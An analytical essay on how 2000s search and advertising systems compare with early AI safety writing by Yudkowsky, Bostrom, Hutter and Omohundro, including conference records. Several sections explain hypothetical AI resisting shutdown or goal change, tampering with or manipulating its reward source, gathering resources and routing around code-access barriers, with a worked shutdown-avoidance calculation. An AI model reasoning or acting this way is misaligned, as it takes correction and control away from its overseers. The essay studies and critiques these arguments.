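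Bottou and colleagues tried to get around such problems by varying the auction's settings at random on live traffic. They used 12 million pages collected over four weeks to estimate how other settings would have performed. They also maximised the estimated value of the adverts to advertisers instead of Microsoft's revenue, with a limit on the average number of adverts above the search results. Bing could no longer improve its score just by raising prices or filling the page with adverts.

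They also warned that too many irrelevant adverts can teach users to ignore adverts. *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, describes how Google measured this effect, known as ad blindness. Google showed two groups of users different adverts for a long period, and then showed both groups the same ones. If one group still clicked less, its members had probably learned to ignore the adverts. The results led Google to halve the number of search adverts on phones. Users benefited, but the researchers could make the case for the change partly because annoying users cost Google money in the long run.

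Feedback loops between separate programs are harder to find. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, gives the example of a web page where one system selects products and another selects related reviews. If engineers improve the first system, users click on different things, which changes the data the second system learns from. The engineers who run the review system may see its results shift without having changed anything.

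### Manipulation by outsiders

Advertisers and website owners learned how the systems worked and exploited them. Bottou and colleagues mention that an advertiser could temporarily raise its bids to push up an irrelevant advert, or write a deceptive one that drew many clicks and sent people to a spam site. Around 2008 Google had what Kim called a huge problem with content farms, which paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. In response, Kim started a team to measure page quality.

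Academics had begun to analyse this kind of contest by 2004. *Adversarial Classification*, by Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues, treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer looks for the easiest changes that will get a message past the filter, such as adding innocent words. The filter's designer can work out those changes in advance and make the filter check whether an innocent-looking message could be altered spam. In experiments, a filter designed this way did much better than an ordinary one.

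Shyong Lam and John Riedl tested the effect of fake ratings in the same year, in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. They added invented users to a large set of real film ratings to push particular films up the recommendations. Programs that compared users were more vulnerable than programs that compared items, as Amazon's did. Operators got little warning of an attack from the standard accuracy measures.

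This research resembles AI safety work in assuming an intelligent opponent who will search for any weakness in a rule. However, its opponents were people outside the system, whereas the safety writers worried that the system itself would look for gaps in the rules its designers had given it.

### Harms the companies could not measure

The companies relied heavily on trial and error. Google (2008) reports that it launched more than 450 improvements to its search in 2007 and evaluated every one. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas that teams tested at Microsoft improved the metrics they were meant to improve. A company can tolerate that many failures if it can try each idea on some of its users and withdraw the bad ones. The Bing bug occurred in such an experiment. Trial and error is much less useful when nobody can reverse the failure.

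Engineers could record only the failures they noticed. An experiment compares two groups of users, so it can detect a harm only if the harm appears in the company's metrics and affects one group more than the other. Bottou and colleagues wrote that a typical test took a couple of months, and that it was practically impossible to model the combined effect of several weeks of auctions on users. If a search engine slowly changed the beliefs of both groups equally, the experiment would show no difference. It would also miss the harm to someone who never used the search engine but was the subject of a false story it spread, because that person would not be in the data.

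Google's engineers knew their metrics were incomplete. *Ranking for Research*, an internal presentation from November 2018, lists 18 aspects of search quality, including privacy, social fairness and the health of the wider web, and says it is tough to capture everything in a metric.

The same presentation told staff not to discuss political bias in search in writing, and to discuss the use of clicks only with colleagues who needed to know. It warned that spammers, competitors and people suing the company would exploit anything that leaked. Some of this secrecy was reasonable, since a published ranking formula is easier to cheat, but the secrecy also made the systems harder for outsiders to study.

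Rajaraman's second post, *How Google Measures Search Quality* (2008), stated that Google did not use data on users' behaviour to tune its ranking algorithm. Some specialists were sceptical. Daniel Tunkelang wrote in the comments that he could not believe Norvig and his colleagues would waste so much data. Nayak testified 15 years later that Navboost, a ranking system that memorises users' clicks, dated back to at least 2005. The post and the testimony may both be true if Norvig meant only that Google used human ratings to choose between ranking formulas, and was not describing the data that went into them. But most people who read the post in 2008 would have concluded that clicks had little to do with Google's ranking.

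An outsider in 2007 could have read the papers on spam, fake ratings and the limits of accuracy metrics. The accounts of Bing's bug and its feedback loops did not appear until 2012, and Lehman's slides became public only in 2023, as evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

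## What the early AI safety writers analysed

The early safety writers rarely drew on the papers that web engineers had published. Their main texts start from a machine that has a goal, predicts the effects of its actions and can often change its own program. Some of their conclusions also hold for software that ranks adverts, but others depend on abilities that no web system of the 2000s had.

### Friendly AI

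*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is an almost book-length account of how to build a machine that would help people and not harm them. It uses "Friendly AI" for any system at least capable of "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals". Its default case is a "seed AI", a program that improves itself until it is superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology, a process that might take only weeks or hours.

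Such a machine has supergoals, which it values for their own sake, and subgoals, which it values because they lead to something else. In Yudkowsky's example, A is worth 14.81 and event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, so E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the machine learns that E does not lead to A, E loses that value. The machine's choices therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its goals. For example, if it wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire.

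Yudkowsky thought teaching an AI about right and wrong would be much like teaching it anything else. To him, the unusual problem was building an AI that wanted to learn this and would treat its goals as possibly mistaken when its programmers corrected it.

He discussed commercial software briefly, but set it aside because he was looking for threats to the whole species. He wrote that any given commercial system was unlikely to threaten humanity, "certainly not as of April 2001", though such systems "aren't getting any stupider". He advised companies to choose designs to which they could add stronger safeguards later, and accepted that a company would not want its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive about layoffs.

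One of Yudkowsky's reasons for concentrating on superintelligence was the number of lives at stake. An AI in charge of a city's traffic might endanger a few million people, while a superintelligence would endanger billions. By a strict count of lives, a 0.1 per cent chance of the superintelligence matters as much as the certainty of the traffic system, since 0.1 per cent of six billion is six million. Yudkowsky did not follow such sums strictly, but he thought the stakes should help decide which cases to prepare for. He still held this view in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), where he compared himself to the bank robber who robbed banks "because that's where the money is".

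Yudkowsky also had an engineering reason for focusing on powerful AI. He argued that an AI that stays Friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably stay Friendly when it directs traffic, just as a bridge built for tanks will carry a minivan. This argument works only if the smaller system can implement the safe design. Yudkowsky's design needed an AI that could understand its programmers' intentions and doubt its own goals. A click predictor made of weighted features could do neither, so even a complete theory of Friendly AI would not have solved most of the problems Bing's engineers faced.

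One of Yudkowsky's proposed safeguards was simple enough for programs of the time. He imagined a primitive self-improving program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. If the program made 50,000 within 24 hours, a counter would shut it down and page the programmers. He wrote that the counter should run after every improvement, because a program on a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. Google's advert model later adjusted its weights far more than 50,000 times a day, but these adjustments were small corrections to its predictions and gave it no new abilities. A counter of this kind would have needed some way to tell ordinary learning from redesign.

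### Paperclips and diamonds

Nick Bostrom began the abstract of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) by writing that the issues raised by superintelligence were "quite distinct from any ethical problems arising in current automation and information systems". His definition of superintelligence excluded IBM's chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one thing, and corporations because they were too loosely organised to be a single intellect.

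Bostrom's "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" describes a paperclip maker that resists any attempt to change its goal, for a reason Bostrom called elementary. An agent that wants X has a reason not to change itself to want Y if it expects the change to make X less likely. The argument assumes that the agent can think about its own future goals, but it does not depend on how the agent is built. Bostrom left that open, and said a superintelligence could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

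He also described a less obvious failure, a "false utopia", in which a superintelligence might create a world that people today would approve of but that had permanently lost something essential to human life.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to specify a goal that would avoid such outcomes. He said that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence". He gave two examples of how a goal could go wrong. An AI whose users press a reward button whenever it pleases them may end up filling the solar system with ever-larger records of reward, and one that programmers train to make people smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces.

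Yudkowsky's own proposal was that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act only where those wishes largely agree. He illustrated this with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

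A click records what someone chose, which may not be what they wanted. If someone clicks a misleading thumbnail, a system that learns from the click will offer more of the same. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in search of better evidence of what people wanted. Yudkowsky's distinction between what people choose and what they want therefore fits recommender systems well, but his remedy doesn't, because he thought it required a generally intelligent AI. He wrote that ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for the task. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

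### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a researcher then working in Switzerland, gave the most exact description of the kind of agent these writers had in mind. He introduced the agent, called AIXI, in 2000 and published a book about it, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2005.

AIXI is a formula for choosing actions with unlimited computing power. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that would have produced exactly what it has seen so far, and treats each as a possible description of the world. Shorter programs get more weight. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

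Σ 2^(−length of program) × total reward that the program predicts

The sum covers all the programs that fit the record. The total runs up to a fixed horizon, and the agent assumes it will choose its later actions the same way.

Suppose only two programs fit the agent's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so the agent gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Action A will earn a reward of 5 if the shorter program is right and nothing if the longer one is. Action B will earn 3 if the shorter program is right and 10 if the longer one is. The expected reward is 0.8 × 5 = 4 for A and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 for B, so the agent chooses B.

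AIXI gave the safety writers something definite to reason about, although nobody can run it because no computer can check every possible program. It has no handwritten facts or rules about the world and learns everything from its inputs, so it is closer in this way to a click predictor than to a program that follows rules. Like Bing's advert server, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value, but it can pursue a reward a million steps away by any means its outputs allow.

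The reward is one of AIXI's inputs, so an agent that could control the source of its reward would have no reason to earn it as its designers intended. Hutter acknowledged in his book that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. In his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey of the Singularity Institute argued more generally that such an agent pursues the reward itself, whatever its designers meant the reward to stand for. He proposed an agent that starts out unsure which of many utility functions is right and learns from evidence.

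AIXI is a poor model of an agent that rewrites itself. The formula places the agent outside the world it predicts, so the agent cannot treat its own hardware as something to repair or upgrade. The argument about self-improvement came from other, much less formal work.

### The basic drives

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had published research on machine learning, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would share certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. He gave a ten-minute version of the argument in Memphis in March 2008, using a chess-playing robot as the example. The transcript appears in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

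1. An intelligent system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. It loses out if its preferences run in a circle. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round and round and waste fuel. A theorem from economics implies that a system can avoid all such losses only if it behaves as though it maximises the expected value of a utility function.
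3. A better algorithm will improve everything the system does from then on. The system will therefore try to improve itself, and will study its own workings first to avoid mistakes.
4. If its utility function changed, its future self would work towards something else. By the present function this would be a bad result, so the system will protect the function.
5. A robot that is switched off wins no more chess games, so it will try to stay on.
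6. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. The system will try to get more of them, and will not mind whom it hurts unless its utility function gives it a reason to.

A small calculation shows how step 5 works. Suppose the robot expects to win 100 games if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will unplug it before it starts. Its expected number of wins is 90. If it can prevent the unplugging by giving up the time it needs to win 5 games, it expects to win 95, so it does this even without a fear of death or an instinct for survival.

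Omohundro did not think that programmers could easily forbid these actions. If they denied an intelligent system access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve and might build a second program to do the work. His later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds that a system could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out.

He recognised that a system might change its utility function in exceptional cases. It might delete a part it never expected to use, to save storage space, or add a desire for revenge and let its opponents know, to deter them from attacking. He also did not think that every system would cheat on its own score. A robot whose goal is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible can raise the number without playing, but doing so would achieve nothing for a robot whose goal is to win actual games.

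Omohundro said it made no difference whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But he required that it be able to predict, at least roughly, the results of its actions and take them into account. Ordinary chess programs look many moves ahead but do not resist being unplugged, because they model only what will happen on the board. The robot in his argument must also represent itself as a machine that can be unplugged.

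Step 2 is weaker than it may look. The theorem specifies how a system must behave to avoid certain losses, but it does not show that a real system will rebuild itself to meet that standard. Yudkowsky made the related point on a mailing list in 2004 that, in the original mathematics, "wanting is deduced from deciding", so a utility function summarises a set of consistent choices and need not exist as a separate part of the machine. Bing's advert server already met the standard within its narrow task, because it ranked adverts by numerical score and such a ranking cannot be circular. Yet it had none of the drives, so having a utility function is not enough to produce them.

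### The claim that they studied symbolic AI

Yudkowsky knew the difference between rule-based and learned systems before the Singularity Institute existed. His *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (1998) defined classical AI as the view that computers think by manipulating meaningful symbols. Connectionists, whose approach underlies neural networks, held that nobody could program intelligence explicitly. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky told readers to ignore the "classical-AI look" of his diagrams, since a box labelled "Goal B" might stand for a tangle of memories and experiences.

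Yudkowsky's own theory, which was neither symbolic nor connectionist, divided a mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation (*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, 2002). Programmers would write the lowest levels directly, and the AI would form its concepts from experience.

In November 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a blog post about people who asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems, which follow rules taken from human specialists. He rejected the choice. He wrote that logic was good for drawing valid conclusions from clear-cut facts but was a small part of thinking, and that old-fashioned logical AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

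He was less harsh about neural networks. He explained that engineers train them by adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and agreed that this worked well on many practical problems. He thought a neural network was easier to analyse than a logic program, because more of the real work took place inside the computer. But neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years, and he objected to people who advertised them as the revolutionary alternative. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, reposted a summary that called the two approaches "just two different designs out of many possible ones".

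One reader replied that a neural network could profitably learn which films people would like. The reader added sarcastically that if the same network could not teach a robot to count, its builder could just find a different customer. Film recommendation was the subject of the Netflix Prize at the time, but the reader mentioned it only to show how little such a network understood.

The argument over logic and neural networks left out much of what the web companies used, such as logistic regression, tables of similar products and counts of word sequences. Microsoft's RankNet was a neural network, which was unusual among the systems of the decade.

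The label "symbolic" fits one part of the safety writers' thinking. Bostrom recommended a "definite, declarative goal-structure" so that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, and Omohundro wanted the utility function written out explicitly. Yudkowsky told companies to prefer explicit goals because an AI could understand and improve them. All three expected a safe machine to have a goal that somebody could state clearly, whatever methods produced the rest of its mind. Search advertising had such a goal, since engineers had written the auction rule.

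Machine ethics fits the label "AI safety" better. In the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson worked with Chris Armen to build a program called MedEthEx. When a patient refused treatment, it advised the health worker whether to accept the decision or try again to persuade the patient.

The program described each case with numbers from −2 to +2, which recorded how far each option satisfied or violated three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. It learned a rule from a handful of cases that ethicists had already judged. Under that rule, the worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a great benefit. For example, the worker should try again if a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic out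 of an irrational fear of medicine, but should accept the refusal if it comes from long-held religious beliefs.

MedEthEx learned from examples, but it learned a logical rule that a person could read and dispute. People had already done the hardest part when they represented a frightened patient's situation as three numbers. Other researchers in machine ethics moved further away from explicit rules. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines* compared "top-down" systems, which apply an ethical theory, with "bottom-up" ones, which learn or evolve their behaviour, and favoured a mixture.

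The Singularity Institute's writers mostly thought that explicit moral rules would fail. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) argued for a system that would discover what people would want on reflection, rather than one programmed with a particular moral theory. Muehlhauser and Helm also wrote about machine ethics, but they began with an AI that improves itself until nobody can stop it.

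### Learning from examples

The safety writers came closest to web systems when they discussed what a machine learns from data. Their favourite example was a story in which researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the army tried it. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

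Yudkowsky (2006) told the story of a neural network that was trained to detect tanks but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. He warned that it might be apocryphal in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which was published in 2008. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) expressed the same doubt, reported that almost everyone in the field had heard some version, and quoted a researcher who avoided the words "neural network" when he discussed funding with the military. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin later claimed to be the source, in an email that appears in *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*. He recalled suggesting this explanation after a talk about a network that detected tanks, so the story may have begun with a suggestion from the audience rather than a confirmed failure. In his version the tanks were in the sunny picture.

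Distribution shift is a real problem even if the tank story is untrue. In May 2008 Rajaraman reported that Google feared a learned ranking formula might produce disastrous results on unfamiliar queries. This would have been a better example than the tanks because it involved a working product at a named company and came from a named witness.

Yudkowsky used the tank example to criticise Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that those machines would pursue human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with these values might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Making real people smile would be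 the only way it could please its trainers during development, but once it had enough power, it could find easier ways to set off the same recogniser.

In a public exchange with Yudkowsky in June 2006, Hibbard objected that a machine clever enough to rule the world could surely tell a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky agreed that it could, but thought this missed the point. If the training examples label three smiling people as good, and various dogs, cats and boats as bad, then a rule that accepts smiley faces and a rule that rejects them can both fit the examples perfectly. A new picture of a smiley face doesn't show which rule the trainers meant, so a more intelligent machine may still adopt the wrong one.

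Hibbard answered that people largely agree about what counts as human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same category. He had already changed his proposal in 2004 so that people's agreement would train the machine's idea of happiness, and he now wanted this learning to continue indefinitely. Yudkowsky thought the machine might then produce tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!".

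Hibbard was right that more varied examples would exclude many bad rules. But his new proposal depended on a signal of agreement, which is also a proxy metric. Google's click data show why more examples may not be enough, since people click on both helpful pages and deceptive headlines.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an August 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*, where he argued that people draw the boundaries of a category such as "happiness" using values they seldom notice. A machine without those values could agree with them on every training example and still disagree on the later cases that mattered. The argument applies to any system that learns from labels, whether or not it is intelligent.

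The 2006 chapter also warned that engineers might create a dangerous AI by combining algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding why the whole system worked, and expecting the result to be friendly. Google similarly made much of its progress by trying changes and keeping the ones that improved its measures. Yudkowsky saw this style of engineering as a possible route to catastrophe, but he did not examine what it was already producing.

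Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post on superstimuli came closer to describing the effects of the web companies on their users. A superstimulus is an artificial object that triggers an instinct more strongly than anything in the environment where the instinct evolved, as a chocolate bar does by being sweeter and fattier than anything our ancestors could gather. Yudkowsky also mentioned people who had died after playing online games for days. He blamed the market, in which each company has an incentive to make its product slightly more tempting than its rivals'. The same argument applies to a recommender system that maximises clicks, where software takes the place of product designers by testing thousands of videos and keeping the most tempting ones. However, the post is about commerce and self-control, and Yudkowsky did not present it as part of AI safety.

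Bostrom and Yudkowsky once analysed an ordinary learned system, in work from around 2011. They imagined a bank that uses machine learning to assess mortgage applications. The program is not given applicants' race, but it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If it is a neural network, the bank may be unable to find out why. With a more transparent program, the bank might find that it relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods. They concluded that such software should be predictable, open to inspection and hard to manipulate. They then turned to general intelligence, where they expected different problems.

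### Google in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the best-known book to come out of this work. In the opening chapter, Bostrom surveys the AI of the time and calls Google's search engine arguably the greatest AI system yet built. But he mentions it in a list of achievements, along with speech recognition, game-playing programs and other software. He then notes that nearly all these systems are narrow, and turns to machines with general intelligence.

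Bostrom did treat one kind of deployed software, automated trading programs, as a source of warnings. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes, while these programs sold to one another. He concluded that simple programs can have unexpected effects when they interact, and that a program will go on following its instructions after the assumptions behind them have failed. He also pointed out that an automatic rule had helped end the crash by suspending trading for a few seconds.

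These lessons would have applied to search and advertising too. Bottou and colleagues had described interacting feedback loops at Bing two years earlier. But a flash crash is easier to notice, since it has a date, a graph and an official investigation. Bostrom did not analyse Google's search engine as even a small danger. The book also discusses AI that works as a tool, which had been the subject of a public argument in 2012, with Google Maps as the main example.

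### What applies to an advert ranker

The safety writers' arguments need different things from a machine. The table compares them with the search advertising systems of the 2000s.

| Argument | What the machine needs | Search adverts in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| A rule learned from examples may fail on new cases | A model trained on limited data | Applies |
| Maximising a measure may defeat its purpose | An imperfect measure | Applies |
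| People's choices may differ from what they would want if they knew more | Training on people's choices | Applies |
| The machine may tamper with its own score | Actions that can reach the score | Did not apply, although outsiders could fake clicks |
| The machine will resist being switched off | A model of its own future and a way to influence it | Did not apply |
| The machine will gather resources | Long-term plans and a wide choice of actions | Did not apply |
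| The machine will improve itself and protect its goal | The ability to change its own program | Did not apply; engineers made the changes |

A longer horizon would not have been enough to make an advert server resist its engineers. Suppose the server earns 3 cents each time it shows an advert. If it counts only the current showing, it loses nothing by being shut down afterwards. If it counts the next million showings, it would lose $30,000, so preventing a shutdown would be worth more than showing any advert. But all it can do is show adverts, so it still has no way to prevent the shutdown.

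An advertising system might be able to influence the people who see its adverts. For example, if some videos make people click more often, a video recommender scored on each user's clicks over the next year would learn to show those videos. It would raise its score by changing its users, even with no knowledge of itself and no ability to change its own code. Omohundro's argument covers machines that change their own programs or take resources from others, and this recommender would do neither.

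## What conference records show

The safety writers' published work may understate their interest in web systems, because people say things at conferences that they never write up. Between 2007 and 2012 they or their close allies met people from Google at least four times in the San Francisco Bay Area, at two Singularity Summits, a talk in Google's offices and a conference that Google hosted. Programmes, transcripts and blog posts record part of what they discussed. The people who hoped or feared that AGI was coming were very curious about Google, but mostly about whether it would build an AGI.

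### The Summit of September 2007

Omohundro and Norvig spoke within a day of each other at the Singularity Summit. Norvig opened the second morning. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index posted on LessWrong, lists Omohundro's talk before Norvig's, but Omohundro's own site dates it to the second day.

*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes a rational machine as having two separate parts, a set of beliefs about what will happen and a utility function. Most AI researchers worked on the beliefs. Omohundro thought the critical issue now was the choice of utility function, because "what we ask for may not be what we want".

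Search advertising had the same two parts, in its click predictor and its auction rule. Omohundro said that his argument applied to all AIs, since any rational system would want to improve itself. But none of his examples came from the web. They included a chess program that resists being switched off, a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, and American corporations, which he compared to AIs because they have a mandate to maximise profit.

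Norvig doubted that anything sudden was about to happen. He had searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the words "unlike previous" and, according to *Google and Continuous Improvement*, saw no difference between the latest claimed breakthroughs and those claimed since 1968. He also used Google as an example of how badly people forecast technology. Bailey recounts his comparison with a 1986 Arthur C. Clarke novel set 1,500 years in the future, in which one person at a time can search a few billion pages and waits tens of seconds for an answer. Twenty years after the novel came out, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second.

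Norvig then said AGI would need probabilistic first-order logic, which represents facts about objects and their relations and gives each fact a degree of certainty. It would also need hierarchical representation, which builds up from pixels to lines to faces to people in a crowd. The system would have to learn over both efficiently from lots of data and keep updating itself.

After the talk, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks asked whether any behaviour had emerged from Google's enormous systems that surprised the company. Norvig began his reply with the remark about game theory. According to Farber's report for the technology site ZDNet, which survives in copies on blogs, he then said that Google had copied and indexed the web and assumed that the index reflected it. "Now we understand that we are in co-evolution," Norvig said. Whenever Google made a change, the web changed and Google then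 changed in response, because Google and the people trying to raise their sites' rankings were watching each other. He added that computers had also behaved unexpectedly at a much lower level, when balancing bandwidth between switches.

Suppose Google gives extra weight to pages whose titles contain the words of the query. Site owners rewrite their titles to match popular queries, so a matching title becomes weaker evidence that a page is good. Google reduces the weight, and the owners look for another signal to imitate. Because the ranking formula changes the pages it later ranks, Google's engineers have to keep adjusting the weights.

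In Omohundro's theory, a rational machine considers the consequences of each action, including later ones, before it chooses. This raises an obvious question about what a ranking system would do if it took the web's reaction into account. It might, for instance, favour rankings that led site owners to write pages it could score more easily. Neither Farber's report nor *Google and Continuous Improvement* records a follow-up to Norvig's answer, from Omohundro or anybody else. Farber was well placed to see the connection, because he had interviewed Omohundro for a ZDNet podcast before the Summit, but his report goes straight on to Norvig's views about AGI.

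Norvig told an audience worried about the unexpected effects of AI that Google's software had produced one. The reply that Bailey records came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and concerned whether economic figures understate technological progress. Omohundro could reasonably have replied that his theory did not apply. Google's engineers still set the ranking formula by hand in 2007, so people made the decisions on both sides.

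Web search also came up on the first morning. Barney Pell ran Powerset, a start-up that wanted to let people search in ordinary language. He predicted a virtuous circle in which better AI led to better products, more revenue and so more money for AGI. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) includes one audience question about the effect on users, which was whether it would help people learn. Pell gave a definite yes.

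Some speakers did treat existing software as a danger. Bailey reports that James Hughes, of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, pointed to the Storm worm, a malicious program that had infected over 50 million computers and launched attacks when it detected attempts to stop it. Hughes also speculated that minds with wills of their own might evolve from primitive AIs already on the internet. The worm was closer to the safety writers' usual concerns than a search engine was, because it spread itself and resisted being stopped.

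People at the 2007 Singularity Summit may have discussed co-evolution privately, but most of their conversations went unrecorded. Bailey's and Omohundro's attendance figures range from 600 to 1,000. In the blog post *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), one attendee mentions meeting Omohundro, Norvig and Pell. The post includes a paragraph on the venture capital available to AGI companies but doesn't report what the three men said.

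Norvig would probably have answered questions about the effects of search if people had asked. In February 2006 he had joined the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd and Geoffrey Bowker, director of a centre for science, technology and society, on a panel at Santa Clara University titled *The Ethics and Politics of Search Engines* (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, 2006).

### Seven years of Summits

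MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the conferences from 2006 to 2012, lists about 150 talks and panels. None of the titles mentions web search, advertising or recommendations. Thirty-five mention the singularity, general intelligence, superintelligence, self-improving AI, an intelligence explosion or Friendly AI, not counting titles that only name the Summit itself. Many of the other talks and panels have little to do with AI. The 2010 Summit, for example, covered regeneration in mice and the intelligence of animals.

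Titles are a crude guide to what speakers discussed. Norvig's 2007 talk was titled "The history and future of technological change", so anyone searching the list for web systems would miss his remarks about co-evolution. The count is better evidence of what the organisers thought would attract an audience.

The organisers did include some working AI. They invited talks on self-driving cars in 2006 and 2009, and in 2011 four items on the programme concerned Watson, the IBM computer that had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Self-driving cars and Watson both did things that people recognise as requiring intelligence, and could be presented as steps towards AGI. A program that ranked adverts was harder to present that way, although far more people encountered one every day.

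Norvig returned in 2012 with a talk, "Channeling the Flood of Data", in which he checked his 2007 list against Google's work on learning from images. The best-known example of that work was a neural network that Google researchers had described in June. They trained it on 10 million unlabeled stills from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond strongly to cats' faces.

The network matched several items on the list. It learned from a great deal of data and built complicated features from simple ones, much as Norvig had described with his example of pixels, lines and faces. But it used no first-order logic, and the researchers trained it on a fixed collection of pictures, so it did not keep updating itself. By 2012, a Google product had entered the Summit's discussion of AGI in a new way. YouTube had supplied the pictures, and the discussion was about what a machine could learn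 from them. How YouTube's recommendations affected viewers was a separate subject, even though the company changed the recommendations' objective from clicks to watch time that same year.

### Goertzel at Google

Ben Goertzel had already asked whether Google was working on AGI. He ran a small AGI company, Novamente, and the Singularity Institute listed him as its director of research in 2007. That May he gave a talk on AGI to researchers and engineers at Google, and afterwards wrote about the visit in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, 2007).

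People in the AGI community suspected that Google had a secret project. The company had money and computers, it had hired many AI researchers, and its co-founder Larry Page had said that the ultimate search engine would understand everything in the world. Goertzel mentioned the rumour to Norvig, who joked about it when he introduced the talk.

In Goertzel's paraphrase, Page asked Norvig whether Google should be doing something about "Strong AI", meaning a thinking machine. Norvig opened the company's planning software, which he had to modify because it did not go far enough into the future, and entered "Human-level intelligence" for 2030. Within an hour somebody had added "Human-level intelligence: Macintosh port", due 90 days later.

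Goertzel took the date, which was 23 years away, half seriously. He wondered whether Norvig had chosen it to leave AGI to other people. Norvig also told him that he saw himself as building tools to speed up the work of future AGI researchers and everyone else.

Goertzel concluded that Google was making no serious effort to build AGI and would not succeed with its existing methods. The company hired people mainly for their ability to write code, and its approach to AI relied on data, which for him included text, maps and "data regarding clicks on ads". He thought AGI was a deep conceptual problem about how thinking works, and that great coding and plenty of data would produce useful narrow AI but not AGI. He predicted that if Google ever had an AGI, it would have bought it rather than built it.

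One of his readers supported him with an example from Google Translate, which had used the Spanish word for a door lock when translating text about a boat going through a lock. The reader reasoned that a company working on AGI would have software that made better use of context.

At least one leading member of the Singularity Institute looked at Google's click data in 2007 and decided that it was not a path to AGI. He did not ask how the systems that used this data affected their users. He came close when he wrote that he could say a lot about Google's slogan, "Don't Be Evil", as a philosophy of Friendly AI, but he decided to "resist the urge".

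Goertzel had a commercial interest in this argument. He admitted that Google's lack of interest in AGI suited his own company, and if he was right, a small firm with the right theory could beat a rich one with more data. Later events only partly supported him. In 2014 Google bought the AI company DeepMind, two of whose founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had spoken at the 2010 Summit. But the success of language models trained on enormous quantities of web text has since shown that he badly underestimated what data could do.

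### The AGI conferences

Researchers who shared Goertzel's ambition had their own annual conference from 2008. The first was held in Memphis, where Omohundro gave his talk about the chess robot. The organisers described the conference as the only major series devoted entirely to creating AI with general intelligence "at the human level and ultimately beyond" (AGI Conference, 2011). Papers about adverts would have been off topic, so their absence from the programmes is only weak evidence about attendees' interests.

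The sessions on ethics are more informative, because speakers could have used any AI system as an example. The AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* for March 2009 includes Selmer Bringsjord's "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" and Mark Waser's "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines". Goertzel asked whether ethical AGI might come from "sousveillance", in which ordinary people watch those in power.

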